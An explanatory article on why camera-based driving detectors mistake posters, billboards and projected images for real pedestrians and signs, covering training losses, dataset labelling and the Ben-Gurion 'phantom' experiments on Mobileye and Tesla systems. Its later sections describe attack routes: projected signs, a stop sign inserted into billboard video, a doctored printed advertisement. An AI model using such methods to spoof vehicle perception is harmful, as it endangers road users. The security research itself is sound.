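# Telling objects from pictures of objects in camera-only detection

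## What goes wrong when a detector sees a picture of an object?

An object detector is a model that takes in a photograph or video frame and returns a rectangle around each object it finds, with a class such as "pedestrian" or "stop sign" and a confidence score. Carmakers use detectors in driverless cars and in driver-assistance systems, which steer and brake while a human supervises. A detector learns its classes from images, and a camera records much the same pattern of pixels from a poster of a person as from the person. A car may therefore brake for an advertisement. A flat image can also make a solid surface look like open road, in which case the car may fail to brake.

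### From pixels to boxes

A colour image reaches the computer as a grid of numbers, three per pixel, for the amounts of red, green and blue. Most modern detectors pass the grid through a neural network, a long chain of simple arithmetic steps. Early steps respond to small local patterns such as an edge or a change of colour. Later ones combine these into larger patterns such as a wheel, a pair of legs or a red octagon. For each of many candidate positions, the network outputs four numbers that define a rectangle, plus a score for every class it was trained to detect. Several rectangles usually cover the same object, so a clean-up step keeps the highest-scoring one and drops those that overlap it heavily. Rectangles that score above a threshold chosen by the developers go on to the rest of the driving software.

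The network's behaviour depends on its weights, the multipliers in its arithmetic, which are set by training. People first draw a rectangle around each object of interest in a large collection of photographs and label its class. The network then makes guesses on the same photographs, a formula measures how far those guesses are from the human labels, and the training program adjusts the weights to reduce the difference. This repeats until the errors stop falling.

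An ordinary label consists of a rectangle and a class name, and does not record whether the object was physically there. The confidence score of a detector trained on such labels therefore measures only how well a patch of pixels fits what the network learned for a class. A score of 0.95 for "pedestrian" does not mean there is a 95% chance that somebody is standing in the road. A large, sharp, well-lit poster of a person can score higher than a real person half hidden at dusk.

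After the detector draws a rectangle around an object, other software follows the rectangle from frame to frame, estimates how far away the object is, and decides whether to slow down. A detector that boxes a poster in a laboratory has failed at only the first of these stages, all of which have failed when a car stops for a poster.

### What cameras can reveal about depth

Camera-only sensing uses cameras and no instrument that measures distance directly, such as radar or LiDAR (which times reflected laser light). Tesla is the best-known user. According to CarsGuide's *For your safety we strongly advise against it*, the company began in 2021 to replace other sensors in stages with a camera system it calls Tesla Vision.

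Cameras still pick up a good deal of depth information from four sources. A single still image contains pictorial cues: distant things look smaller, parallel lines converge, near objects cover far ones, and shading suggests shape. Two cameras mounted apart add disparity, the shift in an object's position between their images, which is larger for nearer objects. One camera on a moving car gets similar information over time from motion parallax, because near things move across the image faster than far things. The last source is focus. A lens can make only a limited range of distances fully sharp, so changing the focus sharpens some parts of a scene and blurs others.

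A poster reproduces the pictorial cues of whatever it depicts, but the other three sources of depth information depend on the flat paper. When a car drives past a printed street scene, the printed child and the houses behind her move across the image as parts of one flat sheet, and a refocusing lens sharpens or blurs them together. (Blur already in the photograph is a pictorial cue, since it remains when the car's lens refocuses.) Levy, Nassi and colleagues (2022) use this difference in *EyeDAS*, a software check for cars with a single video camera. They observe that autofocus alternately blurs a real object and its background.

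So camera video can contain the information needed to tell a poster from a person, but the software may not extract it. A detector that processes one frame at a time can use only the pictorial cues.

### Two errors that call for different responses

One error is a false alarm, in which the system treats a pictured object as real and, for example, brakes for a child on a poster. The other is a missed obstacle, in which a picture hides a real surface and, for example, the car drives at a wall because a road is painted on it. Testers have since staged this case with real walls. A fix for the first error can make the second worse.

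A filter that deletes every detection it judges to be a picture can also hide a real obstacle. If a child is painted on a wall beside the road, the filter correctly removes the child from the car's list of hazards. But if the wall stands across the road and the painted child is the only thing the software has detected there, deleting it makes the software treat the path as clear. The software needs to determine separately what kind of thing it has detected and whether something solid is in the way.

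| In the camera image | Physically there | Right response | Characteristic error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Child, on a wall beside the road | A wall out of the car's path | Drive on | Braking for a child |
| Child, on a wall across the road | A wall in the car's path | Stop for the wall | Dismissing the child and the wall together |
| Person, on the back of a bus ahead | A bus | Follow the bus as usual | Braking for a pedestrian |
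| Stop sign, on a roadside billboard | A billboard | Drive on | Stopping at a junction that does not exist |
| Open road, on a wall across the road | A wall in the car's path | Stop | Driving into it |

Unlike the other objects, a genuine stop sign is itself a flat printed plate, so flatness cannot distinguish it from its picture. It is genuine because a road authority put it there to govern that stretch of road, and the evidence for that is its size, mounting and surroundings. Depth helps only indirectly, for instance by showing that the octagon lies in the same plane as the rest of a large board.

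### A bus in Sydney and a billboard

Levy and colleagues illustrate the first error with two unplanned incidents on public roads. Both accounts come originally from the car's driver.

In September 2020, buses in Sydney carried advertisements for the radio presenter Ben Fordham. EFTM's *Ben Fordham can stop Tesla traffic all over town* (2020) relayed a tweet saying that a Tesla on Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance system, kept stopping because it mistook Fordham's picture for a pedestrian about to step out from behind the bus. The source was David Jones, an electronics engineer with a YouTube channel named EEVBlog; B&T's *Tesla Autopilot Amusingly Confuses Ben Fordham’s Bus Poster Ad As Real Pedestrian* dates his video to 27 September. The reports differ on the details. B&T places the face on the back of the buses and says the advertisements threw "Tesla cars" into disarray, though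 it identifies one driver. Automotive World's *The limits of computer vision are coming into sharp focus* places it on the side of a bus and says the car came to a standstill. EFTM attributes the error to a "facial recognition feature" without giving evidence, but a detector can find pedestrians without recognising faces.

It seems safe to accept that a Tesla braked near the bus. The cause is less certain, because neither EFTM nor B&T gives any data from the car or any comment from Tesla, and there is another possible explanation. Tesla's *Self-Driving Limitations and Warnings*, a page from the Model S manual, warns that cruise control may brake unnecessarily when the car follows another vehicle closely or detects one in an adjacent lane. A city bus could create either condition without an advertisement on it. A record of how the software classified Fordham's face would show which explanation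 is right, and a few drives behind a plain bus might too.

The billboard case is better documented. On 14 April 2021 Andy Weedman, a Model 3 owner, tweeted that his car "kept slamming on the brakes" where there was no stop sign, and that he noticed the billboard only after a few drives. Jalopnik's *This Billboard That Confuses Tesla Autopilot Is A Good Reminder* describes the billboard as a reminder to stop for school buses, showing a stop sign beside an enormous police officer. Weedman also filmed the behaviour. Futurism's *Tesla Keeps “Slamming on the Brakes” When It Sees Stop Sign* reports that in the video the car is travelling at 35 miles per hour with Autopilot on when it brakes to a stop in the middle of the road.

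Repetition at one spot makes a chance malfunction unlikely, but it doesn't quite prove that the billboard was responsible, since a faulty map entry would also stop a car at the same place every time. *Traffic Light and Stop Sign Control*, another page of Tesla's Model S manual, explains that the function relies heavily on the forward cameras but also uses GPS and map data, though Weedman's 2021 software may have differed. Tesla warns on the same page that the function may wrongly detect a stop sign and slow the car unexpectedly, but does not mention pictures. The billboard is still by far the most likely explanation, and covering it for one drive would have settled the question.

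Neither incident is clean evidence about camera-only cars because, as Levy and colleagues note, Teslas also carried radar and ultrasonic sensors. They attribute the braking to a "safety first" policy under which one sensor's detection is enough. This is an outside interpretation of Tesla's design, and *Phantom of the ADAS* (Nassi, Mirsky and colleagues, 2020) presents nearly the same explanation as a belief. The policy may not be needed to explain these two cases, since radar might not have contradicted the camera in either one. A radar aimed at the bus would have detected a large solid object, and radar cannot read signs.

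Misclassifying a real object can look similar to mistaking a picture for the object it shows, but it is a different failure. OECD's *Tesla Autopilot Mistakes Burger King Logo for Stop Sign* (2020), an entry in a monitor of AI incidents, describes a Tesla that slowed for a restaurant's roadside logo. The logo is not a picture of a stop sign, so even a perfect test for pictures would not have helped.

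Stories of the first kind still circulate, but with less evidence behind them. Early in 2026, John McDermid, a software expert at the University of York, described a driverless car that made an emergency stop for life-size pictures of film actors on the side of a bus. Guessing Headlights' *Waymo Panic-Stopped at a Bus Ad* names the robotaxi company Waymo in its headline but acknowledges that McDermid did not name it. He also gave no date, and the film came out in 2015, so the story provides very little evidence about current systems.

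The errors in these accounts were unintentional, but Nassi and colleagues have produced the same error on purpose with projectors and screens. They use "phantom" to mean a depthless image that someone shows to a driver-assistance system to deceive it.

### Two rates, and a warning about "true positives"

Anecdotes show that an error can happen, but measuring how often it happens takes two numbers. The picture acceptance rate is the share of pictured objects that a system treats as real. The real-object rejection rate is the share of real objects that it dismisses as pictures. Both are needed because a system could get a rejection rate of zero by treating everything as real, including posters, or an acceptance rate of zero by dismissing everything as a picture, including people it would then hit. Jalopnik described the same trade-off in the billboard case, noting that a Tesla trained to ignore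 stop signs on billboards might also ignore a real stop sign in front of one.

Levy and colleagues ran seven standard detectors on people, animals and vehicles pictured on billboards in dash-cam videos from seven cities. The detectors accepted between 71.42% and 100% of the pictures as real objects. All seven rates are whole multiples of 1/42, so the test probably contained just 42 pictures. A version of YOLOv3 scored 100%, partly because the researchers had used YOLOv3 to collect the pictures, and any it missed were left out of the test. The results are good evidence that detectors often accept pictures that another detector has accepted, but weaker evidence of the share of all roadside pictures that a detector would accept.

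In Levy and colleagues' own check, one setting accepted no pictures but rejected 3.2% of real objects, while another accepted 2.4% of pictures but rejected no real objects. About 95% of the 2,000 objects in their collection were real, so applying the first setting to the whole collection would reject about 61 real people, animals and vehicles in order to remove about 100 pictures. For this reason, they call any rejection of real objects impractical and prefer the second setting.

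Neither rate covers the painted wall, because both apply only to objects the detector has boxed, and it may box nothing when the car mistakes a wall for open road. The measure for that error is how often the car fails to stop.

Papers on the subject seldom use the terms "picture acceptance rate" and "real-object rejection rate". They report true and false positive rates, whose meaning depends on which class is called positive. Levy and colleagues treat real objects as positives, so their true positive rate is the share of real objects kept, and their false positive rate is the picture acceptance rate. Writers who see the task as catching fakes may treat pictures as positives, which makes the false positive rate the real-object rejection rate. In ordinary detection research, a true positive is a box that matches a human label, which could include a box around a poster if the labeller drew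 one there. Nassi and colleagues report a true positive rate of 0.994 and a false positive rate of zero for their countermeasure, but their abstract does not state which class is positive. If phantoms are the positives, theệ countermeasure misses 0.6% of phantoms and rejects no real objects. If real objects are the positives, it rejects 0.6% of real objects and accepts no phantoms.

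## Why does training on appearance not separate objects from pictures?

A detector might mistake a poster for a person because the image contains nothing that distinguishes the two, or because the network does not use the difference that the image does contain. Geometry guarantees that the information will sometimes be missing, but only in a special case that is rare on streets. The explanation for the bus in Sydney and the school-bus billboard is instead how people label training images and the formula that training minimises.

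### Different scenes, same pixels

A camera records the direction light comes from and does not record how far it has travelled. In the simplest model, the pinhole camera, a point X metres to the side, Y metres up and Z metres ahead appears in the image at

x = fX / Z and y = fY / Z,

where f is the focal length in pixels. Doubling X, Y and Z together leaves x and y unchanged, so every point along a line of sight lands on the same pixel. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a person 1.8 metres tall and 20 metres away is 90 pixels tall in the image. So is a 0.9-metre print at 10 metres, or a 3.6-metre figure on a billboard at 40 metres.

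The same reasoning applies to a whole scene. If a flat sheet stood between the camera and a street, and each point on the sheet were coloured to match the light that would cross it on the way to the lens, the camera would record the same image with or without the sheet. Real prints are less exact, because ink cannot match the brightness of the sky and the dots are visible at close range. But cameras have limited resolution and a limited number of brightness levels, so they cannot distinguish the print from the street if the differences are below those limits.

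If an image of a person and an image of a picture of a person match pixel for pixel, a program whose only input is one image must treat them alike. It either accepts both as real or rejects both, so its picture acceptance rate and real-object rejection rate add up to 100%, whatever the network's size or training. Random guessing can change the two rates but not their sum. The program should still treat the image as a real person, because real people are more common than perfect pictures of them and hitting a person is far worse than braking for a poster.

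A picture on a flat sheet matches the object it shows from only one viewpoint. From a metre to the side, the lines of sight to the object cross the sheet in different places, so the sheet would need different colours to match. A moving car leaves the matching viewpoint almost at once, but this helps only a detector that compares frames.

### The evidence ordinary pictures leave

Most roadside pictures are far from this limiting case. A poster has an edge, and often lettering across it. The figure may be cut off at the waist, have a face as large as a door, or stand with its feet two metres above the pavement. It may have been lit from the left in a studio, on a street where the sun is on the right. Glossy paper reflects the sky, and a screen can show a grid of dots. Few people who saw a single still of the Sydney bus would think Ben Fordham was standing in the road.

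Detectors can miss evidence as plain as this. In *bAdvertisement*, Nassi, Shams and colleagues (2022) show that one standard detector draws boxes around the people in a bus advertisement, and that another detects a faint traffic sign they made by slightly reducing the green in a grey background. They then tested the Mobileye 630 PRO, an add-on windscreen unit that warns the driver but does not steer or brake. They projected traffic signs onto a white screen, first in the correct colours and then in colours that no real sign has, and drove towards the screen at about 25 kilometres per hour. The unit reported every sign as real. It also reported signs projected onto the leaves of a tree as real.

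Nassi and colleagues conclude that the unit classifies signs by shape and ignores colour and context. That is slightly stronger than the experiment supports, because a unit that lowered its score for a sign on a tree, but kept it above the threshold, would have behaved the same way. They also do not say how many signs they projected or how often they repeated each run. The designers could have chosen to ignore colour, since paint fades and street lamps change its colour. Still, the unit failed on a sign hanging in foliage, which should be an easy case.

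### What the loss rewards

A common training formula, or loss, is cross-entropy. For each example it equals −ln(p), where p is the probability the network assigned to the labelled answer. The loss is about 0.01 when p is 0.99 and about 4.6 when p is 0.01.

Suppose a developer has 1,000 training images, each containing one human figure. The figure is a real person in 995 of them and is on a poster in the other five. A "shape-only" network uses only the figure itself, and gives all 1,000 a probability of 0.99 of being a person. A "context" network also uses frames, sizes and positions, and gives the real people 0.99 and the posters 0.01. The context network is the better one for a car, but it gets the lower loss only if the annotators labelled the posters as not being people.

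| Annotators' treatment of the five posters | Average loss, shape-only network | Average loss, context network | Push on a poster's score in the shape-only network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled "person" | 0.010 | 0.033 | Up, 0.01 |
| Masked | 0.010 | 0.010 | None |
| Labelled as background | 0.033 | 0.010 | Down, 0.99 |

If the posters are labeled "person", the context network's total loss is about 10.0 on the 995 real people and 23.0 on the five posters. Its average loss is more than three times that of the shape-only network, so training penalizes the distinction the developer wants.

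Masking means that the training program skips a region when it adds up the loss. Masking a poster therefore teaches the network nothing about posters, as the last column of the table shows. With this loss, the direct push on an example's score is the label (1 for a person, 0 for background) minus the network's current probability. If the network gives a poster a probability of 0.99, labelling the poster as background produces a push of 0 − 0.99, which is a strong correction. A masked poster gets no direct push, so the network goes on scoring it by its resemblance to the people it learned from.

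In detection, an annotator can label something as background by not drawing a box around it, because the program normally treats everything outside the boxes as background. A missing box and a masked region may look much the same to someone browsing the dataset, but they affect training quite differently.

The table shows that just five posters in 1,000 make up 70% of the shape-only network's loss when they count as background. Their rarity is still a problem, because a real training set has many other sources of error. If the network gave each of 100 half-hidden people a score of only 0.5, they would add about 69 to the total loss, three times as much as the posters. Five examples are also easy to memorise. A network could lower its training loss by learning the colours of those five advertisements, and still accept a new poster as real. If the training images contain no posters, the two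 networks have exactly the same loss.

The developer could count each poster 100 times in training. That helps if the network can learn to use the surroundings. If it can't, the best single probability it can give to every human figure falls from 0.995 to 995/1,495, or about 0.67, which lowers the confidence scores of real people as well as posters. A heavier penalty for accepting pictures can therefore raise the real-object rejection rate unless the network can tell the two apart.

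### How annotators label pictures

All three treatments in the table appear in the instructions for real datasets, sometimes for the same kind of picture.

Google's Open Images records the distinction most directly. According to Open Images' *Subset with Bounding Boxes (600 classes)*, each box has a class and a separate attribute, IsDepiction. The attribute is 1 if the object is a depiction, "not a real physical instance", 0 if it is not, and −1 if this is unknown. The definition gives a cartoon and a drawing as examples, but its wording would also cover a photograph on a billboard. A drawing of a cat still has the class "cat", so a training program that reads only the coordinates and the class, which is all an ordinary detector needs, will train the detector to classify the drawing as a cat. The attribute affects training only if the developer uses it to remove or mask those boxes, or to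 train a separate output for "depiction".

Ma, Ushiku and Sagara (2022), in *The Effect of Improving Annotation Quality on Object Detection Datasets*, hired annotators to relabel parts of Open Images and of MS COCO, a widely used collection of everyday photographs. They instructed the COCO annotators to box a person or car "shown on TV or poster", but their Open Images instructions list a person or car on a poster as a negative example. A detector trained on the relabeled COCO images would therefore learn to detect people and cars on posters, while one trained on the relabeled Open Images photographs would learn to ignore them. The team wrote both sets of instructions, so they do not establish what the original annotators did.

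Under the COCO instructions, annotators also draw a box around a person on a poster, but treat dolls, statues, and paintings and illustrations of people as negative examples. A network that learned this rule perfectly would separate photographs from drawings, and would detect a photographic poster of a pedestrian as a person because it looks realistic.

Pedestrian datasets made for driving tend to use masking. *CityPersons* (2017) adds boxes around people to 5,000 street images from 27 cities in Germany and neighbouring countries. According to *What Demands Attention in Urban Street Scenes* (2025), a survey of street-scene datasets, figures on posters and reflections in windows go into a category named "ignore". *NOH-NMS* (2020), a paper on detecting people in crowds, counts about 35,000 people and 13,000 ignore regions in the dataset, and describes the regions as "fake humans like statues".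 It does not count pictures separately, so 13,000 is only an upper limit on their number. The annotators could evidently pick out posters, which suggests that ordinary street images contain enough evidence to distinguish them from people, but masking removes those examples from training.

There is a reasonable case for masking, since the makers of a pedestrian dataset want to measure how well detectors find pedestrians, and it is awkward to penalise a detector for responding to a human shape on a poster. But benchmarks usually apply the same exemption when they score a detector. A box around an ignored poster then counts as neither a success nor a false alarm, so a detector can label all of those posters as pedestrians without lowering its score.

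*The EuroCity Persons Dataset* (2018) sets a broader rule, under which annotators draw an ignore region around people less than 20 pixels tall, groups they cannot separate, and anything they doubt belongs to the class. People behind glass get ordinary boxes, but if an annotator cannot decide whether a figure in a shop window is a customer or a mannequin, that doubt is a reason to mask it. The rule therefore tends to remove the hardest examples, which a network would most need in order to learn the difference.

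Annotators also make mistakes. *What Demands Attention in Urban Street Scenes* shows the label "person-group-far-away" applied to figures on posters, reflections on cars and passengers seen through bus windows. The effect depends on how the training program handles that label. If it masks the region, the network learns nothing from the poster, but if it merges the label into "person", the poster becomes a positive example.

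Traffic sign datasets need a separate attribute for whether a sign governs the road, because the sign's class cannot record this. *The Mapillary Traffic Sign Dataset for Detection and Classification* (2019) sorts signs from around the world into 313 classes by matching them to templates, and groups templates with the same meaning and a similar appearance into one class. The stop sign photographed for the school-bus billboard would match the stop-sign template as well as a genuine sign does, so both would be in the same class.

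Datasets recorded with LiDAR give annotators better evidence for telling objects from pictures. *nuScenes* (2020) has 23 classes, reduced to ten for its detection task, and none of them is for pictures, so an annotator must either label a pictured pedestrian as a pedestrian or leave it unlabelled. The paper calls it essential to use both camera and LiDAR data when labelling, and with LiDAR an annotator can see that a poster is a flat board. If the annotator leaves the poster unboxed, a camera detector trained on the same scenes learns to treat it as background. *nuScenes* also uses masking, but for another purpose. Annotators did not box individual bicycles in bike racks, so the researchers deleted the LiDAR points inside the racks during training to avoid teaching the network that parked bicycles are background.

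Face blurring in *nuScenes* could undermine what a network learns about posters. To protect privacy, *nuScenes* blurred the faces found by a face detector, but only where they overlapped the box of a known pedestrian or vehicle. A face on a roadside poster would therefore stay sharp, while the face of a real pedestrian nearby would be blurred. A network could lower its loss by treating a blurred face as a sign of a real person, and that cue would disappear outside the dataset. The effect may be small, since most faces in street images cover only a few pixels, but it shows that correct labels do not guarantee that a network learns the intended difference.

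Waymo says it labels the camera images and LiDAR data in the Waymo Open Dataset independently, so a box in an image need not match a solid object in the LiDAR data. This makes the written rule for camera annotators more important. Waymo also marks some areas as "No Label Zones", which lets a training program leave them out instead of treating unlabelled cars there as background.

### How people see pictures

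People looking at a photograph usually notice both the flat surface and the scene it shows. *Seeing Depth with One Eye and Pictorial Space*, an essay on the philosophy of vision, notes that philosophers tend to treat these as two separate objects of sight. Frames and reflections help reveal the surface. The essay credits Koenderink, van Doorn and Kappers (1994) with reviving the idea that, without these clues, perspective, shading and occlusion alone can give as vivid an impression of depth as seeing with two eyes. In later experiments, people who looked at flat images with one eye through a small opening reported such depth.

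Vision scientists disagree about what this means. The essay cites Westheimer, who held that viewing with one eye gives no real sensation of depth, and itself argues that people understand depth in pictures much as they understand written words. It gives the example of Mike May, who gained his sight after long blindness. For more than six months he could not recognise drawings of a cube, which he described as "squares with lines". On this view, one-eyed depth in the real world comes from optical blur, the same cue a camera gets by refocusing. But the essay concedes that people can consciously notice the blur only about 4% of the time, and its claim that vision uses blur too slight to notice is contested.

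Whichever account is right, people can find a picture's surface in ways that a single-frame detector cannot. They have two eyes and can move their heads, and a child who reaches for a pictured apple feels the paper.

People can still be fooled when they lose these advantages. Trompe-l'oeil painters imitate depth closely enough to deceive the eye, usually from a chosen spot. In the church of Sant'Ignazio in Rome, Andrea Pozzo painted columns and open sky on the nave ceiling, and a disc in the floor marks the place to stand. From there the painted columns seem to continue the real walls, but from a few steps away they appear to lean. The ceiling is also too far away for having two eyes to help much in judging depth.

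## How have projected and displayed pictures been used to deceive driving systems?

Driving systems have been deceived by much cruder pictures than Pozzo's ceiling, which deceives people who stand on the right spot. Between 2019 and 2022, a group at Ben-Gurion University of the Negev in Israel deceived two driving systems with a projector, a television and a printed lottery advertisement.

Researchers have used projected and displayed pictures to deceive two driving systems. One was the Mobileye 630 PRO, an add-on unit that warns the driver but cannot steer or brake. The other was Autopilot in a Tesla Model X, first on Tesla's HW 2.5 hardware and later on its successor, HW 3. The pictures were ordinary images of signs, people and lane markings. The researchers did not need to know how either system worked inside.

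### False signs on a warning display

The first tests were on a Mobileye unit. In *MobilBye* (2019), Nassi, Ben-Netanel and colleagues showed it false traffic signs of varying colour, shape, size and duration. *Spoofing Mobileye 630's Video Camera Using a Projector*, a 2021 workshop paper by Nassi, Nassi and colleagues, gives detailed results. In their most realistic test, a drone projected a speed-limit sign onto a building beside a city street, and the unit displayed a limit of 90 km/h where the real limit was 30. This could have caused harm only if the driver believed the display.

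The unit was not indiscriminate. The researchers gave a speed-limit sign seven wrong outlines, including a triangle, a hexagon, a star and an arrow, and the unit detected none of them. So a wrong outline could stop a detection, although wrong colours and a background of leaves had not. (The 2021 paper also reports a colour test, with the same model of car, speed and arrangement of screen and projector as the one in *bAdvertisement*, so the two may be one experiment reported twice and not a replication.)

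The 2021 paper concludes that the unit considers only a sign's shape, but in another of the paper's tests, the unit usually ignored signs with the correct outline and an unfamiliar number. The researchers projected 21 speed limits that they say real signs do not carry. The paper says the unit does not ignore incorrect speed limits, but it ignored 15 of these, including 27, 43 and 200. It read 69 as 60, 71 as 70, 88 as 80, and both 180 and 190 as 110, and it displayed the limit of 5 correctly. The results look like those of a classifier that picks the closest known sign and displays nothing when none is close.

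The researchers made 20 drives for every hour of the day and found that the deception could work at any hour but worked best in the evening and at night. Ars Technica's 2019 article *Signs from above* describes the brightest condition tested as roughly noon on a cloudy day, so the results give little evidence about direct sun. A sign had to appear for only 100 milliseconds. Shorter flashes failed, probably because of the camera's frame rate.

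### A lottery advertisement

Unlike a projection, a printed image doesn't need anyone to keep it running. For *bAdvertisement*, Nassi and colleagues chose a lottery advertisement because its winning numbers looked like speed-limit signs. They changed one number from 35 to 30, a limit the Mobileye unit recognises, and stuck the print on the back of a car to imitate an advertisement on a bus. A second car carrying the unit followed it around a closed car park, and the unit reported a 30 km/h limit.

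It also reported a 50 km/h limit, but the 50 was already in the original advertisement, so that reading required no tampering. The researchers present this as a way to make a car speed up, but it is equally good evidence that an advertisement can cause the error unintentionally, as the school-bus billboard seems to have done.

They also argue that a false sign matters more than a false person. If a car mistakes a face on a bus for a pedestrian, it slows or stops, which it would have done for the bus anyway, but a false speed limit can make it do something it otherwise wouldn't. The point about signs is sound, but the argument understates the problem with false people. A car following a bus keeps a steady distance, whereas a car that detects somebody stepping out from behind the bus brakes, and the complaint from Sydney was about that braking.

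### What the Tesla did

Unlike the Mobileye unit, Autopilot acts on what it detects. Nassi and colleagues projected an image of a pedestrian onto a closed road and drove a Model X with HW 2.5 towards it on cruise control at 18 miles per hour. The car showed the figure on its dashboard and braked to 14 miles per hour.

Press accounts made the result sound more dramatic than the published measurement. *Split-Second ‘Phantom’ Images Can Fool Tesla’s Autopilot*, an October 2020 Wired article reprinted by the university's security group, Cyber@BGU, says the team made a Tesla stop for a pedestrian that appeared for a fraction of a second. In the published test, the car slowed by four miles per hour, and the researchers describe that test separately from their split-second ones. The result is still clear, because there was nothing on the road except light.

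Projected lane lines that veered across the road also made the same car deviate towards the oncoming lane, according to Threatpost's *Tesla Autopilot Duped By ‘Phantom’ Images* (2020). Cyber@BGU's *How a $300 projector can fool Tesla’s Autopilot*, a reprint from Ars Technica, adds that the owner then braked and took control, so the test does not show how far the car would have gone.

To find out how briefly a picture could appear and still be recognised, the researchers made 24 videos of a stop sign. Each appearance lasted a single frame, about 41 milliseconds, in the first video and a full second in the last. The number of appearances fell from 24 in the first video to one in the last. The Tesla recognised every sign that was visible for more than 416 milliseconds. If the researchers played each video once, that result rests on roughly 120 appearances, which is a reasonable number, though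 they tested only one car with one screen.

Nassi, Mirsky and colleagues (2021), in *Demo*, then put the finding to use on a Model X. They added a stop sign to the corner of a McDonald's advertisement for half a second and played the advertisement on a television on a closed campus road. Autopilot stopped the car in the middle of the road. (The group's website gives the duration as 125 milliseconds, but both papers that describe the test say 500.)

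The television was an imperfect substitute for a digital billboard because it was in the middle of the road, while a real billboard would be off to the side and usually larger and further away. *Demo* also says that the car relied on its camera over depth sensors that had found no depth, but a television in the road is a solid object that radar could detect, so the projected pedestrian is better evidence for that claim.

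Moiseev (2021), in *Tesla and Mobileye autopilots duped by “phantoms”*, an article for the security company Kaspersky, explains that driving systems already wait a moment before accepting a sign, so that dirt on a lens does not set them off. He puts the delay at about 125 milliseconds for the Mobileye unit and 400 for the Tesla. At 60 km/h, a car covers about two metres in the first interval and nearly seven in the second. If the delay were a full second, the car would travel almost 17 metres before the system accepted a sign, and the system would still accept a false one that stayed up for two seconds or was printed on paper.

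### Who could do it, and what they would leave behind

Nassi and colleagues say on their website that these attacks need no special expertise, no knowledge of the model and only a few hundred dollars of equipment, and leave no evidence at the scene. Earlier attacks on driving systems usually needed someone to put stickers on a road or sign, or to analyse the model in advance. The description fits projector attacks well, but not the other two methods.

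| Route | What the attacker needs | What stays behind | What the group tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Projection onto a road or building | A projector near the road, preferably in dim light | Nothing at the scene | A drone against the Mobileye unit, a hand-held projector against the Tesla |
| Sign inside a billboard's video | Control of an internet-connected billboard | Nothing on the road, but perhaps traces in the billboard's computer | A television on a closed road |
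| Sign inside a printed advertisement | Access to a printing firm's computer | The advertisement | A print on the back of a car |

Breaking into a billboard takes skill, although hackers have done it, according to Wired. The printing method also requires a break-in. *bAdvertisement* argues that printing firms are easier targets because the earlier research had alerted billboard owners to the risk, but the researchers tested neither kind of break-in. A print is also the worst choice for an attacker who wants to leave no evidence, because anyone can compare it with the original file.

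Even a projection may leave a record if the car saves its camera video, but knowing to look for it would be harder for an investigator. Andy Weedman needed several drives to notice a billboard that never changed, and a driver whose car brakes for a stop sign that appears for half a second has much less evidence. The researchers suggest extortion, terrorism and mischief as possible motives. Mischief seems the most plausible, since an attacker can't easily control what the cars behind will do.

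The experiments on the Tesla did not demonstrate a fully remote attack. Flight rules prevented the use of the drone in that test, so an assistant held the projector. The drone demonstration involved only the Mobileye unit.

### A flaw, or a system working as designed?

Nassi and colleagues write that phantoms are "definitely not bugs". A programmer can often fix a bug by adding a missing check, but they say the software here does what it was trained to do. They blame models that weren't trained to tell real objects from fake ones. Their remedy, a camera-based check called GhostBusters, therefore adds more trained networks instead of patching the existing code.

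This explanation is consistent with what ordinary labels and losses reward, but it remains an inference for these two products because the group had not seen either company's training data. If engineers at either company chose the behaviour deliberately, retraining the detector would fix only part of the problem.

The researchers emailed their findings to both companies between May and October 2019. Mobileye's position was close to theirs in one respect, since it also denied that there was a vulnerability. Its executives told Ars Technica that they did not count the demonstration as spoofing, a word they kept for inputs that a human would not be expected to recognise as an attack. Ars Technica summarised the rest of the call as a company insisting that its system had seen an image of a street sign, and that this was good enough. (Threatpost later reported almost the same words as Mobileye's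 reply to the researchers, so the phrasing is probably the journalist's.)

That position is defensible for a unit that only displays speed limits, but less convincing for a car that acts on them. According to Ars Technica, the executives said the same level of recognition would also be sufficient in semi-autonomous cars, with other inputs such as GPS to catch the errors. A map could reject a 90 km/h sign on a 30 km/h street, though it might also reject a genuine temporary limit at roadworks. It could not help with a picture of a pedestrian, because maps don't show where pedestrians are. The later experiments also fit Mobileye's definition of spoofing, since a driver could easily miss a sign that appears for half a second in the corner of an advertisement.

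Tesla first declined to comment because the researchers had modified the car's configuration. This objection was valid for the stop-sign test. Threatpost reports that the researchers had switched on an experimental stop-sign feature for it and therefore left it out of the paper. They said the modification did not affect the braking for the pedestrian or the steering towards the oncoming lane. When they sent Tesla the billboard results in 2020, the company replied that Autopilot is for attentive drivers who keep their hands on the wheel and are ready to take over.

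The Ars Technica article that Cyber@BGU reprinted largely supports Tesla. It says the car mostly responded reasonably, and it describes the lane test as an example of the system working properly, since the driver intervened. But it also cites a 2019 survey in which nearly half of drivers thought it safe to take their hands off the wheel with Autopilot on. An attentive driver can correct a drift between lanes, but sudden braking is harder to correct because the car behind may be too close by the time the driver understands what is happening.

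### The record since 2020

In February 2020, Threatpost reported the researchers as saying that nobody had yet encountered a phantom attack in the wild. That was a fair objection to the more alarming headlines, but the statement is more than six years old and can't establish whether that is still true in 2026. It was never strong evidence of safety either, because a successful attack would look to the driver like unexplained braking, which Tesla's manual already warns about, and would probably be recorded as that.

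There also appears to be no published repeat of the phantom experiments on a current production car. This is a serious gap because the newest Tesla hardware the group tested was HW 3, which the company has since replaced, and results may not carry over between generations. InsideEVs describes a test in which a Model Y with HW 3 did not detect a painted wall, while a Cybertruck with the newer HW 4 stopped for it.

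A related paper, *PHANTOM* (2025), uses anamorphic images, which look right only from a particular viewpoint. In the driving simulator CARLA, the images began to deceive detectors once the car was within 10 metres, and their success rate reached 100% before it was 7 metres away. At 50 miles per hour a car covers 7 metres in about a third of a second, so an automatic system would have almost no time to check its initial detection. It would also have little time to brake before passing the image, which limits the harm the error could do at that speed. These results come from a simulator, so they don't show how a commercial car would respond.

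*Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) studies attacks that include projected lane markings and obstacles. Like the Ben-Gurion group, it argues that such pictures exploit a model's intended behavior rather than a defect. Its projections stay on for eight seconds, so they do not test the claim about split-second pictures.

*Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024), a study of altered traffic signs, found that attacks that worked on one commercial model or type of sign did not generally work on others, so the Mobileye and Tesla results may not hold for every car. It also found that commercial systems commonly keep a detected sign in memory until the car has passed it, however long that takes. This makes a real sign harder to hide, because the system needs to detect it only briefly. It could also make a false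 sign more dangerous, because a car with such a system might keep obeying a stop sign that appeared in an advertisement for only half a second.

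## How does a picture of an object differ from an adversarial example?

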